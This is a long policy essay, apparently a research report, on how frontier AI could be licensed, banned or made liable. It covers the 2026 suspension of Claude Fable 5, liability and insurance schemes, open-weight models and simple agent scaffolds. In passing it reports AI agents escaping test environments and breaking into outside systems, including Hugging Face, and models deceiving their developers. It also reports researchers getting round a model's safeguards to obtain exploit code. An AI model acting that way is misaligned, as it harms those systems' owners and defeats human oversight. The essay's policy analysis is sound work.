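No American state licenses frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law begins to apply at training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Renting enough chips for a run of that size costs about $140 million to $200 million at 2025 prices, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 1% of the rental cost. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original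 version would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that rule and brought the law close to California's. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI.

The federal government has relied on companies' promises. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on AI. The accord is voluntary, so officials can't use it to stop a model if a company changes its mind.

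Several bills in Congress would create such a power. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes three:

- The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers only developers who train models above 10²⁶ operations.
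- The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public.

The first two are emergency powers, which officials would use after discovering a danger. Only the third resembles a ban. All three face a divided government, since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 but Trump remains president. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican partner.

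### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government stopped a frontier model even though it had no licensing law for AI. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending software.

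On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

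Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company, confidentially and immediately, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions he cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers exports that might serve military intelligence in specified countries, including Russia and China. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

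These provisions probably don't cover the use of a model. Someone who uses Fable receives answers to questions but never sees the weights or the source code. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can extract some of Fable's abilities by training their own models on enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review's essay finds this unconvincing, because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with effort, yet the rules don't treat giving such a program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

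Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, nevertheless considers the order's legal basis plausible on its face. A company sued the government on 23 June, but the department withdrew the order a week later, so a court had little time to settle the question.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight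 other models, some of them much weaker, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic ran those tests itself and stood to gain from the result, but the government's letter contained no specific evidence to compare them with.

Four members of Congress from both parties then wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked which tests the department had relied on, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. A licensing law would normally settle most of these questions before officials used it.

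The department lifted the order in two steps. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless programming requests more often.

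In effect, Anthropic got a conditional licence that could be withdrawn, under rules nobody had written down beforehand. The company had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law. Informal control has continued since. A June executive order invites developers to offer powerful models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the apparent rule is that companies "voluntarily" wait until they can prove to the government that their safeguards are good.

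The episode supports the chokepoint argument because a single letter to one company took a model away from all its users within hours, without anyone monitoring the public. It also shows that a control requires personal information when it applies only to some users. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to establish every user's nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised that companies using the models should determine which of their own users were foreign. A ban that applied to everyone would not need such checks.

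But the order is a poor legal precedent for a domestic ban. Export law restricted only foreigners' access, so a company that could tell which users were foreign could have kept selling the model to Americans. The order also left Anthropic free to train a successor. It worked because customers reached Fable through servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners could disconnect.

### How the main kinds of liability differ

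Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that the laboratory failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. That would be difficult with frontier AI because courts have had little opportunity to decide what reasonable care means for a developer, much of the evidence is on the laboratory's own computers, and the harm may involve a developer, a cloud provider and a customer.

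Under strict liability, a company that damages a neighbour's house with explosives usually has to pay even if it took every precaution. A laboratory under the same rule would have to consider whether an activity was worth doing at all, since good procedures would no longer protect it in court. The victim would still have to prove that the laboratory's system caused the harm.

Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full amount from any of the responsible parties. Suppose an agent causes $100 million of damage, and a court holds the laboratory 70% responsible and the cloud provider that hosted the agent 30%. If the laboratory is bankrupt, the provider owes the whole $100 million and has little hope of recovering the laboratory's $70 million share. The provider would therefore have a strong reason to examine the laboratory before accepting its business.

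Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, though in the United States they normally do so only when the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly. The law can also require insurance, as it does for most drivers, so that there is money to pay victims.

Aguirre would apply the harshest rules to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Anyone who creates or hosts such a system, but not its end users, would face strict, joint and several liability, and executives could in some cases face personal criminal charges. He wants personal liability because lawsuits take years and are likely to end in fines that mean little to such large companies.

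A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that its system lacks one of the three properties or that it can manage the danger. A personal assistant that is general and autonomous but not very capable would qualify. So would a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a highly capable model that only answers questions. A laboratory would therefore take a much larger legal risk by letting a powerful model act unsupervised than by selling it as a passive adviser. Aguirre hopes that companies would not build the most dangerous combination until they could make it safe. If they went ahead, a judge could issue an injunction to stop them.

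Because the scheme builds on existing law, a legislature could enact it before a new agency had written detailed standards. But Aguirre writes that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks to the public, and that regulation would have to take over.

### When the damage exceeds what the company owns

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when it has too little money to pay the damages it owes. The largest AI risks could make even a rich laboratory judgment-proof.

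If a laboratory releases an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $1 billion. But if the laboratory has only $20 billion in assets, that is the most it can lose, so its own expected loss is $20 million.

Now suppose that $200 million of extra testing would halve the risk. The testing would reduce the expected harm to everyone by $500 million, so it is well worth doing. But it would reduce the laboratory's own expected loss by only $10 million, so a laboratory that cared only about money would skip it. Strict liability wouldn't help, because the laboratory already expects to lose everything it owns if the disaster happens.

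In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes holding developers of advanced AI strictly liable. He would also let courts award punitive damages, without proof of malice or recklessness, after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The award would reflect the larger disaster that the developer had risked but could never have paid for.

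Suppose the agent also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a $10 million accident for the same underlying reason. The laboratory could not pay $980 billion of the damage from the possible disaster, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of that loss is an expected cost of $980 million. To make the laboratory account for that cost in advance, a court would have to award $980 million divided by one-tenth, or $9.8 billion, after the smaller accident. The laboratory could just about afford this, and it would have good reason to pay for the testing.

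The table compares this with insurance, assuming that the premium equals the insurer's expected payout and halves if the laboratory does the testing. It leaves out ordinary compensation for the smaller accident, which adds only $1 million to the expected cost.

| Rule | Laboratory's expected cost | Saving from the $200 million of testing | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $20 million | $10 million | No |
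| Strict liability and $100 billion of compulsory insurance | $120 million | $60 million | No |
| Strict liability and Weil's punitive damages | $1 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| Insurance for the full $1 trillion | $1 billion | $500 million | Yes |

Weil's method also has difficulties. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and an award of $9.8 billion would be 980 times the compensation. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If one jury put it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, their awards would differ a hundredfold. And a laboratory might find it cheaper to prevent the small, visible accidents than to make the agent less dangerous.

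Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their systems become more dangerous. The insurance would provide money for victims. It would also give the insurer, which would have to pay for a disaster, a reason to inspect the laboratory's test results and security arrangements. The insurer could then raise its price or refuse cover. If the law prohibited uninsured work, a refusal would have the same effect as denying a licence. But if the insurer couldn't tell careful laboratories from careless ones, it would charge them the same, and testing wouldn't lower a laboratory's premium.

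Nobody is likely to sell $1 trillion of cover for one company. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have roughly $700 billion of capital between them, and they need it for hurricanes and earthquakes too. American nuclear power faced a smaller version of this problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys about $500 million of insurance for a site, and all operators must contribute to a shared fund if one accident costs more. Together, the insurance and the fund provide around $16 billion. The law limits the industry's liability to about that amount, so Congress would have to decide who paid the rest. An AI scheme could make all the laboratories contribute after one of them caused a disaster. This would give each laboratory a reason to watch the others, but the public would still bear most of a trillion-dollar loss.

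Liability and insurance can deter accidents whose damages companies could pay, but a government that wanted to prevent a catastrophe would need a licence requirement or a ban.

### Would either have caught the escapes of 2026 earlier?

In 2026, several laboratories' agents accessed outside computer systems without authorization. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) cites these incidents as a reason for a federal shutdown power.

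A licence for releases would probably have come too late, because laboratories test agents long before they apply to sell them. A licence that also covered training and internal testing could have done more. Inspectors could have required the laboratory to prove, before each long test, that the agents had no working route to the internet and that somebody would notice if they found one. The inspectors might still have missed the particular faults, but checking whether a test environment is isolated is easier than predicting everything an agent might do inside it.

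California's reporting rule seems less useful for this purpose. It covers losses of control that kill or injure someone, and models that deceive their developers in ways that clearly increase catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into another company's server and hurt nobody, the laboratory might not have to report it.

Lawsuits come after the harm, so they could have prevented the first incidents only if laboratories had expected to pay heavily. Ordinary compensation for a brief intrusion might be a few million dollars, which is little to a company that spends billions on chips. Weil's punitive damages fit better when the actual harm is small but the same lack of control could lead to something much worse. Victims may also notice an intrusion that the laboratory has overlooked. Two bills mentioned by Crowell & Moring, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people sue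 the developers and operators of agents over hacking.

Inspection of test environments therefore had the better chance of catching these incidents early, but no American law required it.

### Do licences protect the companies that already lead?

A common objection to licensing is that large companies can afford lawyers and auditors while new ones can't, so the leaders face less competition. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, makes a related argument that inconsistent state AI laws are particularly expensive for smaller businesses and may drive some services out of states with difficult requirements. His argument mainly supports a single national standard, which could still include licensing.

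Licensing would entrench the leading laboratories more if the threshold for needing a licence were low. Suppose an application costs $5 million. That would add about 3% to the cost of renting chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it would deter few companies that could otherwise afford the run. At the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the chips would cost only $1.5 million to $2 million. The application would cost more than twice as much, and a university or small company might give up. Regulators could charge smaller applicants less, but writing a detailed safety case would still take a lot of work.

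Liability without insurance instead favors small companies. A start-up with $10 million can lose no more than that, however much damage it causes, while a large laboratory has billions at stake. The large laboratory might even pay a small, separate company to do its riskiest work. Compulsory insurance would correct this, but it would also give large companies the advantage again, because an established company could negotiate better terms.

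A ban on new frontier training would entrench the leaders most directly, since they already have the best models and nobody could lawfully train a better one. Plan A tries to limit this by making companies publish the research behind their models, so that any company with enough chips could build something comparable. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. Alexander is less confident. He points out that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as the ban on new open-weight models, and leave out the duty to publish research.

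## What do open weights put beyond a ban's reach?

If Anthropic had already published the weights of Claude Fable 5, the model would still have been running on other people's machines even after Anthropic fully obeyed the government's order.

### Why nobody can recall a published model

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and a gigabit internet connection can download it in a little over an hour. Anyone who has the file can post it on another website or share it over a file-sharing network with no central server. Every copy works as well as the original, so recalling the model would require finding all of them.

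In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies and some did, but the model remained easy to find.

Users can also train a published model further. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 teaching the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions. Altered versions are harder to trace, because a website that searches for the original file won't recognise them. A limit on training would hardly affect this, since a single server with eight H100s would need about a year to reach even the MIRI draft's 10²³ FLOP limit on further training.

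Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer can monitor users, filter requests and ban people only while it controls access to the model. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it, but people with the weights can often undo this training easily. The safeguards on the open models AISI tested barely hindered its tests.

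### How far open models trail closed ones

If governments stopped all new training and publication tomorrow, the public would still have the best open models released so far. The lag between open and closed models therefore shows how much capability a ban would leave publicly available.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models lag the leading models by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better on an index that combines many benchmarks. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up even if there is only a 5% chance that it is really ahead. When the researchers required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the leading model's, the lag grew to six months.

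Open models may trail closed ones by even more than six months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones. It also notes that closed laboratories don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from testing, since private testers often run open models through outside providers, whose software can have bugs that lower scores.

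When the frontier is moving quickly, an open model can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable than the best closed model. By the measure in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model that was only 3.4 months older. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used there, while the best closed model had already reached 60.

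AISI measured only hacking ability, and found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models try to attack a simulated company network without help, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older. In 2025 AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

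The network test is more relevant to a ban on autonomous AI, because the model has to plan and act over many steps. But it is also weaker evidence. AISI has few such networks, they have no active defenders, and the results don't show whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task. AISI adds that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

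Later tests suggest the gap has not closed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability in October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to The Decoder, K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

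A ban in June 2026 would thus have left the public with roughly the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It would have kept the public from getting the large improvement that AISI saw that April in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Alexander expected open models to match Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held, so the date of a ban would matter a lot.

The models already in circulation can do harm too. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

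### Who can run them

To run at full speed, a model needs all its weights in the memory of its chips. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used for each, divided by eight, so a trillion parameters at 4 bits take up 500 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone need at least seven H100s. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and servers normally come with eight chips anyway.

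| Parameters | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | Smallest hardware that holds them |
|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 17.5 GB | One gaming card with 24 GB |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | Seven H100s |
| 2 trillion | 1,000 GB | Thirteen H100s |

Eight H100s cost about $320,000 to buy, or $16 to $24 an hour to rent at 2025 prices. Most hobbyists couldn't afford to buy them, but a university, a medium-sized company or a successful criminal gang could. Ordinary computer memory is much cheaper and can hold the weights, though the model then runs far more slowly. Many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each word they produce. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the model may use any of the parameters for the next word.

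The rules for finding secret training clusters wouldn't cover these servers. Under the MIRI draft, someone with eight H100s could run a trillion-parameter model without declaring anything. An owner could leave up to sixteen undeclared, which would be enough to run a model twice as large.

A model with 35 billion parameters fits on one high-end gaming card, and such models improve quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer cards matched the frontier within a year. Its newer scores are consistent with that. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, scored 145 on Epoch AI's index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of February 2025, scored 142, and OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored 147. Qwen's score is quite uncertain (141 to 151) and was measured on the version that Alibaba runs on its own servers. Compressing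 a model to 4 bits per parameter to fit it on a gaming card usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

By that measure, a home computer in early 2026 could run a model about as good as the best models of a year earlier. But this happened because companies kept training better small models and giving them away. If they stopped, people with gaming cards would have only the last good small model and whatever improvements they could make themselves.

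Small models are also harder to stop with a limit on training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, using 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The MIRI draft would allow a run of that size if inspectors approved it.

### Hosting sites and cloud services

Most people download open models from a few websites, of which Hugging Face is the best known. If a government ordered Hugging Face to delete a model, casual users might give up, and companies with cautious lawyers would avoid unofficial copies. Determined users would go to a mirror in another country, and could confirm that the copy was genuine by checking it against the developer's published digital fingerprint. An order to a hosting site is therefore most useful before a model has spread. It could also slow the spread of new versions that users have altered, as long as the site can recognise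 them.

A ban on the largest open models may be better enforced through the cloud companies that run them for customers. For example, the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* mentions that Z.ai's models are available through Amazon Web Services. A cloud company that offers a model as a service knows which model it is running and could easily withdraw it. Customers without a suitable server would then lose access or have to find a provider abroad. But a customer who rented bare chips could load the same weights without telling the provider.

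In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander doubts that an American ban on serving Chinese models would be very effective. He notes that foreign companies block American users when Washington threatens them, but that people can get around such blocks with software that hides their location. Only technically skilled people would bother, but they are also the most likely to run open models. His argument is convincing for models that fit on a gaming card. For a model that needs seven H100s, skill isn't enough, and a ban on cloud services would exclude many of its current users.

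### Stopping new releases at the source

Governments have a much better chance of preventing the next release. Few companies can afford to train a leading open model. Most of them are Chinese, though OpenAI and Google also publish some open models. All of these companies have offices, staff and large clusters that inspectors could visit.

A limit on training compute might not stop open releases. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that DeepSeek trained V3.2 with 4.2 × 10²⁴. Both runs are well above the MIRI draft's limit but less than a tenth of California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A government that set its limit at 10²⁶ FLOP would have to forbid publishing the weights to stop releases like these.

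The ban would also need wide international support. Even if the United States and China stopped publication, a company in France or the United Arab Emirates, where developers have published open models before, could release one that people everywhere would copy. But the company would need enough chips to train a competitive model, and both Plan A and the MIRI draft would give inspectors a way to prevent that.

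Governments could instead discourage publication by making developers pay for the harm that other people do with their models. Under ordinary negligence law, the developer could blame whoever removed the safeguards and launched the attack. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made this defence harder by requiring developers of the largest models to take reasonable care over altered versions too, unless someone had spent more than $10 million on the further training.

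The European Union's new product liability rules apply to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, so a victim of defective software doesn't have to prove negligence. But they exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Courts may have to decide whether the exemption covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services.

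Strict liability would burden open releases more than closed ones. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the laboratory can fix the fault or disconnect the user, which limits what it will owe. A developer that has published the weights can do neither, so an insurer would probably charge it more or refuse to cover it. Strict liability would deter American companies more than Chinese ones, because an American court would struggle to collect damages from a company whose assets are in China. But if the law also made hosts liable, as Aguirre proposes, American cloud companies might drop Chinese models.

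### Is China closing its models?

China's government has encouraged open models while keeping the power to restrict them. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts warned in July that a change in the rules might be near. Later that month, President Xi Jinping called for more open-source development and, in the same speech, for security and "controllability". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

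On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed new export controls on 23 AI technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the draft. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
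- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities.

The draft also covers some agent technologies, such as those for planning and using tools. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or an online connection to servers in China, but running the model on servers abroad would require permission.

These rules include large exceptions for open models. They don't apply to technology that is already public, including open-source releases, and new open-source exports might receive "automatic authorization". ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that companies therefore have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final. It found only four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters and none trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. A company could also keep its next model just under 2 trillion parameters, much as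 Nvidia designed chips just below the American limits.

The Chinese government has already begun to require companies to register before they export the listed technologies. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open releases in October, according to an account affiliated with state television. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a sign that Beijing is letting open models flow for now but wants it known that it can stop them.

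Some Chinese companies have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models and that Alibaba released its newest flagship model without the weights. It is hard to know how much the draft influenced Alibaba's decision. The company had kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private in September 2025, more than a year before, and a company that wants to sell access has commercial reasons not to give its best model away. Z.ai did publish GLM-5.3 in August, after security reviews and after warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

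The United States has been stricter with closed models than with open ones. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed frontier models, but the framework reportedly doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If that continues, American laboratories could delay a model for months over risks that an open Chinese model would soon bring anyway.

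China's draft is still the best evidence that a government could stop publication at the source. The government already has a registration system and a short list of companies to deal with, and it doesn't need to know who has downloaded anything. But the draft's aims differ from those of a ban. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, but the draft also protects Chinese companies' trade secrets and leaves them free to build more capable models for use in China.

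### What Plan A would give up

Alexander accepts that Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models after 2030 is a real loss of freedom, but he says it has nothing to do with surveillance, because it would stop companies from making the models. He also doubts that many companies would still publish their weights by then. If a leading model costs $10 billion to train in 2030, giving it away will be much harder to justify than it is today.

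*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier, a critic of the plan who has worked for the British government. He objects that the plan presents itself as close to mandatory open source while it bans open weights. The response cites the plan's requirement to publish research, and argues that this would lead to more companies at the frontier, in more countries, with more information available to the public.

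Publishing research addresses the worry about a monopoly better than the worry about independence. Published research is useful to a company that has a large data centre and permission to train models. But a hospital needs the weights if it wants to run a model on its own server so that patients' records never leave the building.

Another critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that without new open models, people could use advanced AI only on computers that governments can monitor. One of Plan A's authors at the AI Futures Project replied that the plan "would still work OK" without the ban on open weights. Plan A is mainly aimed at superintelligence, so it may be able to work alongside open models that lag behind. A government that wanted to ban autonomous agents altogether couldn't drop the ban on open weights, since people could build agents on every new open model.

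Without open weights, researchers would lose some of the models they study. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights. Outside scientists can't examine a closed model's internals unless the company agrees, and it might refuse if the results could embarrass it.

Customers would lose cheaper alternatives to the largest American companies' models. In AISI's tests, one long attempt to attack the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes how open weights give businesses in India and elsewhere more control over their costs and data. Nobody can withdraw a model that a company runs itself, whereas Fable's customers lost access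 overnight because of a dispute that didn't involve them.

People defending against hackers also use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that once a system stops one attack, it can stop millions more. The Next Web also quotes the opposing view that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

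People would keep the open models they already had, so these losses would be small at first. The losses would grow as closed models improved under Plan A's rising limit and left the old open models further behind.

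## Can a ban reach agents that anyone can assemble?

The scaffolding that turns a model into an agent is far easier to make than a chip or a model, and many people give it away.

### How the loop works

Lieret, Jimenez and colleagues, in *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, show how to write a working agent in about 60 lines of code. Suppose a user wants it to fix an error in a file called main.py. The program does the following:

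1. It starts a list of messages that contains the task and tells the model how to mark any command it wants to run.
2. It sends the whole list to the model.
3. It finds the marked command in the model's answer.
4. It runs that command on the computer, for example to open main.py.
5. It adds the model's answer and the command's output to the list, then goes back to step 2.

The loop ends when the model gives the command "exit". If a command fails or takes longer than 30 seconds, a few extra lines of code send the error message to the model so it can try something else.

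The agent is autonomous because the program runs each command without a person's approval. A developer could make the program wait for approval between steps 3 and 4, but a user could delete that code.

The same team publishes mini-SWE-agent, a slightly longer version that many companies and universities use. According to PyPI's *mini-swe-agent*, its core is about 100 lines of code, its only tool is the command line, and it works with any model. SWE-bench, which tests models on real software bugs, reported in July 2025 that mini-SWE-agent solved 65% of the bugs in its "Verified" set. It later scored above 74% with a newer model.

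That test is no longer a good measure of the best models, partly because they may have seen its older problems in training. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired a set of 642 longer programming tasks and tested several systems on it. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 solved 97.5% and 95.6% of the tasks using the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% in Anthropic's, Claude Code. The gaps were wider on the 51 hardest tasks, where Opus 5 solved 98% and GLM-5.3 solved 84%.

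The models may also have memorised some of these fixes, and programming probably suits a command-line agent better than most other work. Still, two models that anyone can download performed nearly as well as the leading closed systems while running in a free program short enough for a student to read in ten minutes.

### How many people use free agents?

Most people who want an agent use one that someone else wrote. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. It is a free program that runs on the user's own device, takes instructions through messaging apps, and can browse the web, manage files and run commands. By default it checks for scheduled tasks every 30 minutes, so it can start work while the user is asleep.

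Willison (2026) noted that by mid-February OpenClaw had 196,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* gives about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks (copies made to change the code) by 26 August. Stars are more like bookmarks than a count of users.

The number of users is much less certain. *After the Party* (2026) counted 62.3 million downloads of OpenClaw "skills", which are add-ons for particular tasks, but one person can download dozens. *ASTELD* (2026) repeats second-hand figures of more than 3 million monthly users and 500,000 running copies in April 2026. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that a scan of the internet on 31 January found 21,639 copies. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the scan could find only copies whose owners had exposed them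 to the internet. A government that tried to find users this way would miss most of the careful ones.

Many users needed help from a company. China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026) reports that five large Chinese cloud providers offered one-click installation within weeks, and that Tencent Cloud passed 100,000 OpenClaw users. Nearly 1,000 people went to an event in Shenzhen where Tencent's engineers installed the program for them, and online sellers charged 100 to 500 yuan to install it remotely.

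A ban could stop companies from offering these services, which would exclude many people who can't follow the instructions themselves. It would hardly affect programmers. Even if GitHub deleted OpenClaw and every fork, copies would remain on people's computers, and anyone could retype a 60-line loop or ask a model to write a new one.

### Does the ability come from the scaffolding or the model?

A government that controlled models could ignore scaffolding, the software built around a model, if an agent's ability came almost entirely from the model itself. But if much of that ability came from scaffolding, agents would keep improving after a ban on new models, because volunteers could keep writing better software for the old ones.

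Researchers can separate the effects of the model and the scaffold, which many call a harness, by keeping the model the same and changing the scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a particularly large difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, and the better result cost about $7,000 less.

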